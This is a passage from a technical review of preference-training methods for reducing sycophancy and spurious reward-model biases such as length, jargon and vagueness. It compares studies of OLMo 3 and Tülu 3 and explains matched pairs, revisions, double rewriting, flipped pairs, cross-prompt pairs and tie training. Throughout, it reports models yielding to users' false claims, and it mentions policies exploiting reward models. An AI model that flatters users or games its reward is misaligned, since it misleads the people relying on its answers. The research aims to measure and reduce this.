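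Each preference pair probably contributes a little to the undesired behaviour. Training on a random 75,000 delta-learning pairs was enough to reach the official DPO checkpoint's level of the behaviour, so a developer could delete most of the dataset and still have the problem.

Changing who writes the responses had a much larger effect. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used pairs that a GPT judge had selected from the outputs of many models, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, and the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy for the chosen and rejected responses, which in practice may mean letting a judge choose from a large pool. A pool reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it, since the judge-selected half of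 OLMo 3's data still raised the rate to 21%.

### Two results for one model

Both studies tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 before and after DPO. The direction and size of the changes can be compared, although the two studies score on different scales.

| Test | OLMo 3, SFT → DPO | Tülu 3, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Objection with no alternative (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% → 31.6% | 11.4% → 7.0% |
| Objection naming a wrong option (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% → 96.7% | 71.4% → 61.2% |
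| Rebuttal naming a wrong answer (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Opinion stated in the prompt (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Requests for advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Much of the conflict between the two studies disappears when they are compared on the same kind of objection. When the user names a wrong option, Blank and colleagues also found almost no change at OLMo 3's DPO stage, because the model was already giving in nearly every time. The large rise occurred only with objections that offer no alternative, which Yang and colleagues did not test. In both studies, DPO made Tülu 3 harder to talk out of a correct answer.

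Yang and colleagues' rebuttal score also combines different situations. In half the cases the wrong claim comes before the question, so the model has no earlier answer to keep or change. The small overall rise in OLMo 3 combines a 6.6-point increase on mathematics with a 4.5-point fall on medicine.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that these situations involve two behaviours with different origins. They examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, not including OLMo 3. Every base model already shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When an objection didn't suggest another answer, the base models they could test mostly kept their answers, and every later checkpoint gave way more often than its base. This increase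 was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3.

They also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model's answer has a lead over the alternative, measured in log-odds, and a user's claim changes the answer only if it reduces that lead to zero or below. A claim that reduces the lead by two units overturns a lead of one but not a lead of three. Post-training made the leads 2 to 20 times larger, so a model can change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight. This could partly explain why Yang and colleagues' base models did worse on rebuttals than the SFT versions.

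Base models sometimes give in to users too, however. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages by writing a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own and then having the user disagree. During OLMo 3's pretraining, an opposing opinion at first raised the probability of a changed verdict by 0.24. The effect grew to 0.59 within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction-style data. Soon afterwards, the model also yielded more often to objections that offered no alternative. All of this happened before SFT, so a "base" model may already have learned a good deal about behaving like an assistant.

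Huang and Cai found that preference training has a clearer effect on which questions a model yields on than on how often it yields. They used earlier checkpoints to predict which questions the final OLMo 3 Instruct model yields on, after allowing for verdicts that change without any pressure. Predictions from the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining error, and those from the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. The average can therefore stay nearly flat, as several in the table do, even when the questions the model yields on change.

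To reconcile the findings directly, researchers could test every OLMo 3 checkpoint from mid-pretraining onwards with both kinds of objection, using the same questions and comparing answers with similar leads. They could then repeat the DPO stage with different response-writing models. Yang et al. and Blank et al. trained or tested checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the same experiments would also be needed on larger models.

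Until then, where to intervene depends on the behaviour. For objections that don't offer an alternative answer, the preference pairs are a sensible target, since changing only who wrote them moved Tülu 3 from 7% to 27%. For objections that name a wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave way 97.5% of the time before preference training. Neutral pairs probably wouldn't change that, so a developer would need different fine-tuning data or pairs that reward the model for keeping a correct answer.

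## Generating pairs that differ in quality and not in the undesired property

If both responses in every preference pair were equally long, training on those pairs would not teach a reward model to favour length. But a reward model that already favours long answers will probably still favour them after training on such pairs. To undo that preference, a developer needs pairs in which length varies without predicting the winner, or in which the shorter response wins.

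### Choosing matched pairs from samples

The easiest method is to sample several responses to each prompt and pair two that differ in quality but match in the undesired property. If that property is length, a developer could pair only responses whose lengths are within 10% of each other and have a judge pick the better one.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried a more general version that doesn't name a property. They ranked the possible pairs by

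(σ(Δr) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where Δr is the gap in reward-model score, e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A pair ranks highly when a small change in the text brings a large gain in reward.

For responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the usual pairing of the best-scoring and worst-scoring responses gave an average difference of 434 edits. Ranking by the formula reduced this to 356 and shrank the average reward gap by 15%. Huang and Goyal report better chat benchmark results in every setting they tried. The smaller reward gap may do little harm, since He, Zhang and colleagues recommend moderate gaps of two or three points on a scale from 0 to 9 in *AIR* (2025).

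The method relies on the reward model to identify which differences improve a response. If that model scores agreement too highly, the pair with the most reward per edit may simply replace "That's a myth" with "You're right", and selecting such pairs will concentrate the bias. Matching pairs on a named property avoids this, but only works if the samples contain suitable pairs. If a policy's good answers are all long and its bad answers are all short, someone has to write good short answers or bad long ones.

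### Revising a weak response

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) created preference pairs by having a stronger model revise the policy's responses, a method they call CLAIR. The revision is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the originals. GPT-4-turbo revised them, with instructions to "minimally improve a student's answer" by making it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. The researchers discarded revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts.

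In their published example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The original answer counts two Paris restaurants in one place and three in another, and the revision corrects the two to three. The revision also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital and removes a closing question to the user. A pair built to reward an accurate count therefore also rewards slightly grander prose.

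The edits made a large difference. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo answer the same prompts from scratch, so the chosen responses came from the same strong model but were not based on the originals. They trained Llama on each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Compared with the starting model, the best checkpoint trained on revisions scored 7.7 percentage points higher, and the best one trained on fresh answers scored 1.7 points lower.

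Those results used APO-zero, a loss that pushes the probability of the chosen response up and the probability of the rejected response down. DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities, so both can fall. With DPO, revisions improved the score by at most 0.6 points, although the best gain was 5.1 points on a later version of the benchmark.

CLAIR also failed to hold length constant. After training on revisions, Llama's responses were 520 characters longer with APO-zero and 966 longer with DPO. When a judge had picked the better of two of Llama's own responses, the increases were 484 and 341, respectively. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length. A less visible problem would remain, because every chosen response contains the reviser's wording and no rejected response does. Training can then reward any habit of the reviser, as happened when one Qwen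 model wrote all the chosen responses in a dataset and a weaker one wrote all the rejected responses.

### Why a rewrite changes more than intended

A language model asked to change one property of a text tends to fix other flaws too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this by changing whether film reviews start with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typos to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each one start with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which makes starting with a vowel seem to lower the score by two points.

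Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o took the corrected review and made it start with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. The two rewrites differ in their first letter but have both lost their typos, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, which is the right answer. For a response y that has the property, the estimate is

effect = r(x, y rewritten without the property, then with it again) − r(x, y rewritten without the property)

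If a response starts without the property, the two rewrites are done in the opposite order. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions: that the incidental changes follow the same distribution in both rewriting directions, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the property. Typo correction fits both assumptions reasonably well. Length fits them less well, because a model usually lengthens an answer by adding content and shortens it by removing content, so the incidental changes depend on the direction and may not cancel. Even when both assumptions hold, the errors cancel only on average, so an individual pair can still differ in unintended ways.

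### A finished pair

The same procedure can produce training data. Suppose a developer wants to reward accuracy on the knuckle question without also rewarding length or warmth, and the policy's draft is "Well done for quitting! Cracking wears down the cartilage, so you've cut your risk of arthritis."

The developer asks a reviser to correct the factual error and leave the tone alone. The reviser returns: "It's good that you're looking after your hands. Studies haven't linked cracking your knuckles to arthritis, though, so stopping hasn't lowered your risk." The facts are now right, but the opening is calmer than the draft's. If the developer used the draft as the rejected response, training on the pair would reward calm openings along with accuracy.

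So the developer sets the draft aside and asks the reviser to put the error back into the correction. The reviser writes, "It's good that you're looking after your hands. Cracking your knuckles wears down the cartilage, so stopping has lowered your risk of arthritis." This version becomes the rejected response, and the correction becomes the chosen one. The same model wrote both, and both have 23 words and the same first sentence.

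The two responses still differ in agreement, since the rejected one endorses what the user believes and no accurate answer to this prompt could do that. The developer can balance agreement only across prompts, by adding a second user who still cracks their knuckles because they have heard that it's harmless. For that user, the accurate answer is the one that agrees. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the agreeing response is preferred as often as it is rejected. If the differences in quality are also similar for both kinds, agreement doesn't correlate with quality. To balance prompts this way, the developer needs to know which users are right.

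### Five biases and the pairs meant to correct them

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to measure biases, then tried to correct them using a simpler kind of pair. They studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each property, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write a response, rewrite it to increase the property, and rewrite it again to reduce the property. The first rewrite was the biased version and the second was the base version. Three people compared each pair. Crowd workers judged four of the properties, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

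They computed two measures for each property:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the biased version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions

A reward model can favour a property about as often as people do and still disagree with them on many individual pairs. On sycophancy, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored it higher slightly less often. Yet the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, not far below the 50% expected from random choice.

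On other properties, the models' preferences were clearly stronger than people's. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% over the five properties. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with the human majorities, most of all on length and vagueness. The judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, so replacing a reward model with a judge of that generation would have made sycophancy worse.

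Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how preferences between two responses correlated with the difference in each property. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model tended to score responses with more of these properties higher, while people mildly disliked them. The training data offer a partial explanation, because annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it.

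Flaws in the rewrites make these figures less reliable. The length instruction was to make the response longer but change nothing else, which can't be done literally. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended duration and a mention of cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. The human majority votes are also noisy, since annotator agreement was only 72% on length and 74% on sycophancy.

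To correct the biases, the researchers used counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding training examples with one property deliberately changed. They took existing preference pairs in which neither response had the property and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response and the labels unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each property. For the structure and jargon properties, they also mixed in some ordinary examples.

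Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The averages conceal very different results for the five properties:

| Property | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
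| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon show a fall in miscalibration that is distinguishable from zero. Even for these two, the models may not have learned when the property is appropriate. After fine-tuning, the models preferred the jargon in about 22% of pairs, and people did in 21%. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about a third of the pairs. Disagreement between the models and people started above 50% and fell by 17 points, so it remained at a third or more. The models apparently learned to dislike jargon about as often as people do, without getting much better at telling where people dislike it.

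### How flipped pairs teach the opposite bias

In a flipped pair, the chosen response was already better than the rejected one, and now only the rejected one has the property. Because this is true of every added pair, the reward model can learn to penalise the property, just as it earlier learned to reward it.

In the earlier example, the better response was longer in 70 of 100 pairs. Adding 40 flipped pairs brings the average length difference down from 0.4 to (70 − 30 − 40)/140, which is zero. Adding 100 brings it to −0.3, and the first training step then penalises length. The right number of flipped pairs depends on how strong the bias was at the start, and for some properties it may be zero.

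This probably explains the last two rows of the table. The reward models already preferred lists about as often as people did, and preferred agreement slightly less often. Flipped pairs lowered both preferences anyway, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The rises are within the margin of error, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also interpret them as overcorrection. It is debatable whether the change for sycophancy is a loss, since a developer may not want to match people's preference for agreement.

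Overcorrection can also affect a property that nobody was trying to change. Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to a public reward model whose developers had tried to remove length bias and other biases from an earlier model. Length bias had fallen by less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

A developer can reduce the risk by measuring skew first and adding flipped pairs only where it exceeds the intended level. Another option is to add the property to the chosen response in half of the new pairs and to the rejected response in the other half, so that it varies without predicting which response is chosen. (Pairs of equally good responses labelled both ways serve the same aim.) Neither precaution helps with a property that the developer hasn't thought of. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs only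 for the five properties they had named, so a reward model that also gave higher scores to rhetorical questions would probably have continued to do so.

### Starting from a stated criterion

One response to this limit is to name the desired quality without naming the undesired properties. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*. Their method, CAPS, starts with a criterion such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and a pool of models generates 20 responses to each prompt. Two LLM judges then score every response from 1 to 10. One scores how well the response meets the criterion, and the other scores overall quality without being shown the criterion.

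CAPS then checks whether the criterion matters for the prompt. It divides the responses into those that score above 7 on the criterion and those that score below, and compares their blind quality scores. The difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread within the groups, must lie between 0.5 and 2. If the criterion is citing sources, a request for a poem would fail this test, because citations do little for a poem. A very large difference also fails, because it often means that one group is trivially bad, such as responses in the wrong language.

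A second test examines each pair. Let Δ_A be the gap between the two responses on the criterion and Δ_B the gap in blind quality. The attribution ratio is

AR = Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

Suppose one response beats another by two points on citations and five points overall. The ratio is 0.4, which suggests that most of the advantage comes from something other than citations. CAPS rejects the pair because the ratio is below 0.6. It ranks the pairs that pass by AR · Δ_B, which favours large differences in quality that the criterion could account for.

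The ratio compares the sizes of two gaps and can't establish that one caused the other. If the chosen response scores four points higher on citations and three points higher overall, the ratio is 1, even if the blind judge awarded all three points for length. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only for ranking, and they acknowledge that the two judges may share biases, since both are the same model with different prompts.

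The selected pairs make good training data. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 20,000 of them scored 35.0% on a strict test of instruction-following, compared with 32.3% after training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs and 25.7% before either. Training on pairs drawn at random from the same pool of responses gave 29.7%, so the selection matters. On a legal benchmark, training on random pairs lowered the model's score by 7.9 points, while training on the selected pairs raised it by 6.6. Each figure comes from a single training run. These benchmarks measure how good the answers are, not whether the model also became less flattering or verbose. The checks are also laborious, with 2,000 medical pairs requiring 5.4 million judge calls at an estimated cost of $1,600 to $1,900.

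D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that the chosen and rejected responses in CLAIR pairs share 43% of their tokens on average. A higher share is better for a method based on small edits, and the share was 39% for pairs picked by a judge from the policy's own responses and 18% for pairs from different models. Wang and colleagues, who present CAPS as an improvement on CLAIR, misread the figure as an overlap of only 43% between the intended and actual differences. Nobody has measured how much of the difference in a CLAIR pair is intended.

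### Covering properties that nobody has named

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of many undesired properties at once, without identifying them or writing new text. It gives each prompt its own two responses and four more from two other randomly chosen prompts. It keeps the original pair's label, labels on-topic responses as better than off-topic ones, and labels two off-topic responses as a tie.

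This works because differences in features such as length cancel out across the new pairs. Suppose chosen responses are D words longer than rejected ones on average. Each prompt now has eight new pairs with an on-topic winner. The winner is on average D words longer when the prompt's own chosen response beats a borrowed rejected one, and D words shorter when its own rejected response beats a borrowed chosen one. The other combinations average zero, so adding the eight pairs to the original reduces the average difference from D to D/9. The same holds for bold type, emojis and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features nobody has thought of.

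In practice, Liu and colleagues kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model predicted badly. After this filtering, the chosen response was longer in close to half of the pairs, compared with about 60% of the original pairs. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used each model to train a policy with DPO. With the new data, the policy's average response fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the adjustment, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%.

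They also planted an artifact by putting "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the chosen responses. In best-of-N selection, the reward model trained with cross-prompt pairs chose responses with this phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. Leaving out the ties lowered the length-adjusted win rate by less than a point.

The on-topic comparisons are crude because they reward any answer to the right question over any answer to the wrong one, and they assume that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt. They don't show which of two relevant answers is more accurate. This may be partly why accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, while the average over all categories rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

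*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines finer comparisons with a similar use of irrelevant prompts. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite an answer so that one of them improves or worsens while as little else as possible changes. Crome labels the better version as chosen. To make the reward model invariant to other differences, Crome also attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. An accurate answer and its damaged copy are equally useless for that question, so anything else that changed in the rewrite, such as length, should earn no reward.

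With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and the Bradley–Terry loss, Crome reached 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for cross-prompt pairing and 79.1% for ordinary training. Most of its advantage over cross-prompt pairing came from safety questions. On the hardest chat comparisons, Crome did better in only three of the six configurations tested. In a version of the model that compares two responses directly, paraphrasing the inputs or adding irrelevant text caused a relative drop in accuracy of 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for cross-prompt pairing, so both remained quite sensitive to changes that should not matter.

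Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by paraphrasing an answer. They think this works less well because a paraphrase can change the content, and because its style changes are unlike those a reward model encounters in use. Another variant rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one while keeping the rejected answer's style. That variant did best on the altered inputs, while the one using irrelevant questions did best on RewardBench.

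A reward model trained with ties on irrelevant questions can detect when an answer is off-topic, so it could learn to ignore length there and still reward it in relevant answers. A linear model couldn't do this, because it has a single weight for length, but a large network has no such restriction. The remaining sensitivity to paraphrase is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

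A developer can also search for responses that exploit the current reward model and add them to its training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that this approach made reward models harder to exploit and improved the policies trained on them. The search can reveal undesired properties that nobody had listed, but only those the search method can reach.

Methods that rely on irrelevant prompts can do little about agreement with the user, because agreement depends on the prompt. When the false answer about knuckles is paired with a question about tax returns, it no longer agrees with the user. Labelling the responses to that question as a tie may train the reward model to ignore a flattering first sentence, but it can't teach the model anything about endorsing a false belief. To address that, the developer still has to name the property and find users on both sides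 of the question.

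## Training on pairs of equally good responses

Agreement with the user is hard to balance because the accurate answer to a factual question either agrees with the user or doesn't. But a developer can vary agreement on a single prompt by using two responses that are equally good or equally bad. For the knuckle question, one false answer could agree that cracking wears down the cartilage, and another could claim that it strengthens the joints. Neither deserves a higher score than the other, so the pair is a tie. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to ordinary preference data, a method they call tie training.

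The developer first has to collect pairs of equally good responses (ties). Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good, or having a model change a response in many ways that shouldn't affect its quality and then checking the result. Their impression is that some companies already record ties but leave them out of training.

The developer then gives the ties balanced labels, either by flipping a coin to decide which response counts as chosen or by entering each pair in the dataset twice, once with each response as chosen. The developer mixes the ties with ordinary pairs and trains a reward model or a DPO policy on all of them with the usual loss. The ordinary pairs are necessary because a model trained only on ties would not learn to score accurate answers above inaccurate ones.

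### Why opposite labels don't cancel

Random labels can teach the model something because, under the Bradley–Terry loss, a label that contradicts the model's current scores has a larger effect than one that confirms them. If every label had the same effect, the labels would cancel, since there are equally many in each direction.

Let m be the score of response A minus the score of response B. Labelling A as chosen gives a loss of −log σ(m), and labelling B as chosen gives −log σ(−m). A tie labelled both ways therefore has the loss

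L(m) = −log σ(m) − log σ(−m)

and its slope is

dL/dm = σ(m) − σ(−m) = tanh(m/2)

Suppose the model scores A two points higher only because A compliments the user on an insightful question. The label that favours A pushes the gap up with strength σ(−2) = 0.12, and the label that favours B pushes it down with strength σ(2) = 0.88. The net push is 0.76 towards a smaller gap. When the gap has shrunk to 0.2, the strengths are 0.45 and 0.55, and the net push is 0.10. When the gap is zero, the pushes cancel and the loss is at its lowest.

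In the linear model used earlier, the score gap is w_q · d_q + w_s · d_s. The responses in a tie have equal quality, so d_q is zero and the whole gap comes from the spurious feature. Training can shrink this gap only by reducing w_s, and the tie does not directly affect w_q. An ordinary pair is a weaker constraint, because the model ranks it correctly with any positive gap, including one that comes partly from a compliment.

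### How far the weight falls

Ordinary preference data generally leave some weight on spurious features even when every label is correct. Under the small-change approximation used earlier to calculate that weight, ties alter only one term. Let k be the number of ties per ordinary pair, and let T be the average squared difference in the spurious feature between tied responses. Then

w_s = 2 · (S_qq · m_s − S_qs · m_q) / (S_qq · (S_ss + k · T) − S_qs²)

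Both causes of spurious weight are in the numerator. The ties do not change the numerator, because their balanced labels average to zero, but they increase the denominator, so the weight shrinks towards zero without changing sign.

In an earlier example, the better response was longer 70% of the time, quality differences varied in size, and the weight on length ended at 12% of the weight on quality. That figure falls to 8.5% if a quarter of the training data are ties that differ in length as much as the ordinary pairs do, and to 5.4% if half are. Doubling the length difference within the ties lowers it to 4.6% with only a quarter of the data as ties, because T depends on the square of the difference.

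With more than one spurious feature, the proof by Moya and colleagues needs an extra assumption, roughly that the ties don't strengthen the remaining pull towards spurious features. This assumption could fail if, for example, long responses also tend to contain lists. Ties between responses that differ only in length could then lower the weight on length but raise the weight on lists, because lists predict some of what length used to predict.

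In simulations of linear models, the measured spurious weights closely followed the theory's formula. The models had five relevant and five spurious features, and the spurious features had five times as much variance in the ties as in the ordinary pairs. With these settings, the formula limits the spurious weights to 32% of their size without ties when ties are 30% of the data, and to 17% when ties are half.

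The weights on the relevant features also improved, moving most of the way towards the values the model would have learned without the spurious features. Both effects remained when the tied responses differed slightly in quality.

### Experiments on networks and hotels

In the neural-network experiment described earlier, accuracy on pairs with reversed correlations stayed near 25% however many ordinary pairs were used for training. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs. Ties made little difference with small training sets, probably because the network had not yet learned the relevant features well. Ties reduced the network's reliance on spurious features but did not eliminate it. In a separate measurement, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features favoured the better response than when they favoured the worse one,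 and adding ties reduced this difference to about 45 points.

The language-model test used the same hotel task as before, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one example, the options are a 2.5-star hotel for $98 a night, 4.6 miles from the user's destination, and a 4-star hotel for $300 a night, 1.9 miles away. The 4-star hotel also has a newer building, a larger lobby and more employees, which are irrelevant to its value.

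Moya and colleagues added ties, which are pairs of hotels of nearly equal value, to 5,000 ordinary pairs, so that ties made up 30% of the data. In the high-contrast ties, one hotel, picked at random, had the most impressive irrelevant details and the other had the least impressive. In the low-contrast ties, the irrelevant details followed the slight difference in value, so the two hotels' details were usually similar. The table gives accuracy in three tests, which differ in how the irrelevant details relate to value.

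| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties saw more data in total, but this alone does not seem to explain the improvement. Low-contrast ties added just as much data and helped less when the correlation was reversed, and adding more ordinary pairs had not helped the neural networks.

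A fairly small proportion of ties produced much of the gain. In runs that varied the proportion, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they made up half.

A model unaffected by the irrelevant details should score about the same in all three tests, so the details probably still affected even the best model here. Oddly, this model also did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed. If the details had a single fixed weight, the score with no correlation should fall between the other two. The linear theory therefore explains the direction of the improvement better than it explains this model's pattern of scores.

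### Choosing which ties to train on

Many ties have almost no effect, because the model already gives both responses nearly the same score. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, describes a method meant to find the useful ones. The developer first trains a model on ordinary pairs alone, uses it to score a pool of candidate ties, and selects some of them. The developer then trains a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

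One way to select is by influence, the predicted reduction in the model's reliance on spurious features if the tie is added with a small weight. It is proportional to

tanh(m/2) · a

The first factor measures how strongly the tie pushes the model. The second, a, measures whether that push reduces the model's current reliance once the other weights have readjusted to fit the ordinary pairs. The second factor can have the opposite sign to m, in which case the tie increases that reliance. When the total weight of the ties is small, their influences add up, so the developer can choose the ties with the largest values. In a linear model, the predictions were accurate to within about 4% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

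Computing influence for a language model takes a lot of compute, since it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. Picking the ties with the largest absolute score gap takes less, because it requires only scoring both responses. If the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution, the expected influence of a tie with gap size m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so larger gaps are better on average, though an individual tie with a large gap may still be a poor choice.

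The main language-model tests again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie contained a hotel profile and a copy with seven irrelevant details replaced. The other task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses from a public dataset, with the safe response always labelled as better. The researchers inserted up to eight blue-diamond emojis into each response, usually putting more in the safe one. Each tie compared a safe response with the same response without the diamonds.

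Accuracy under reversed correlations can be misleading here, because a model that had learned to dislike diamonds would also do well on that test. The researchers therefore included a test in which the irrelevant details carried no information about the better response:

| Ties added | Hotels, correlation removed | Emojis, correlation removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 77.5% |
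| 500 with the largest influence | 93.1% | 79.5% |
| 500 with the largest score gap | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 84.0% |

With correlations reversed, training on 500 random ties gave 74.6% accuracy on hotels and 59.3% on emojis, while training on the 500 with the largest score gaps gave 92.1% and 68.4%. Selecting by score gap takes less computation than selecting by influence, and it did about as well on hotels and better on emojis. Using every tie was better still, so selection mainly saves computation. On the emoji task, however, adding ties lowered accuracy on pairs like the training pairs, from 96.1% with no ties to 92.6% with all of them. Some loss is to be expected when a model stops using a feature that predicts the winner in those pairs.

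Adding ties to a model that has already been through preference training works less well than training from the original starting point, except when there are few ties. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 80.2% after continued training and 95.3% after fresh training. The average squared score gap between tied responses rose from 27.4 to 32.8 after continued training but fell to 0.5 after fresh training. So the continued model chose the better hotel more often than before, even though irrelevant details still had a large effect on its scores.

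The evidence from language models is small in scale and partly synthetic. The Llama results for selected ties average three runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. A single run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also favoured selection, although on hotels with reversed correlations it reached only about 82% when trained on every tie, compared with Llama's 95%. The emoji responses are real, but the spurious feature is artificial and easy to remove without changing anything else. These tests also score the model on pairs of existing responses, so they don't measure whether it writes fewer emojis or whether tie training would make a chat assistant less flattering or verbose.

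### Judging that two responses are equal

Tie training still requires a person or model to judge that two responses are equally good. Small random errors in this judgement do little harm. If one response in a supposed tie is slightly better, the balanced labels push the weight for quality toward zero, but the strength of this push grows with the square of the quality difference, so a small difference has very little effect. If the pair differs ten times as much in length as in quality, the push on the weight for length is a hundred times as strong.

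Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose a judge unknowingly counts a compliment as one point of quality. When this judge calls two responses equal and only one contains a compliment, the one with the compliment is really one point worse. To score the two equally, the model must also add one point for the compliment, so training on these ties pushes the model towards the judge's bias. If ordinary training has made the model add more than one point, the ties will reduce that amount, but not to zero, and if the model adds less than one point, they will increase it.

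Ties therefore can't correct an error that the best available judge also makes. They may still help if the people who check the ties are more careful than those who label the ordinary pairs. For example, a developer might use quick comparisons for most of the data and have experts check a few thousand ties. This should reduce the weight on anything that impresses a hurried reader but not an expert. The hotel and emoji experiments can't show how well this works, because the researchers determined quality themselves and built the ties to match.

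Choosing ties by score gap could increase the effect of annotators' errors. A large gap between two responses that annotators called equal may come from a spurious feature or from a real difference in quality that the annotators missed. In the second case, selecting the largest gaps would collect the annotators' worst mistakes and train the model to ignore quality differences it had scored correctly. This can't happen with the hotel profiles, whose copies are equal by construction, so it needs testing on ties that people have judged.

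### Slight preferences and opposed pairs

If annotators can recognise a near-tie, they could perhaps look harder and label the slightly better response as chosen, so that the pair also teaches the model something about quality. Thornley and colleagues reply that the model learns less about quality when the difference is smaller, while the extra inspection takes work. They also point out that spurious features are most likely to sway annotators in close calls. If annotators pick the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs of equally good responses, the chosen responses will be longer on average, and training will reward length. Assigning the labels by coin flip removes this bias, whichever responses the annotators would have chosen. The reply is strongest for very close pairs, because discarding annotators' labels wastes information when they can reliably see a difference.

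The other alternative is to build opposed pairs, in which the better response has less of the undesired property. Bharadwaj and colleagues' flipped pairs are an example. Thornley and colleagues concede that opposed pairs reduce a spurious weight more per example, but argue that ties nearly match them when the weight is large. Ties come that close only if a tie labelled in both directions counts as one example. If a compliment raises a response's score by 2, a two-way tie has a net push of 0.76, or 0.38 per labelled pair, while an opposed pair has a push of up to 0.88.

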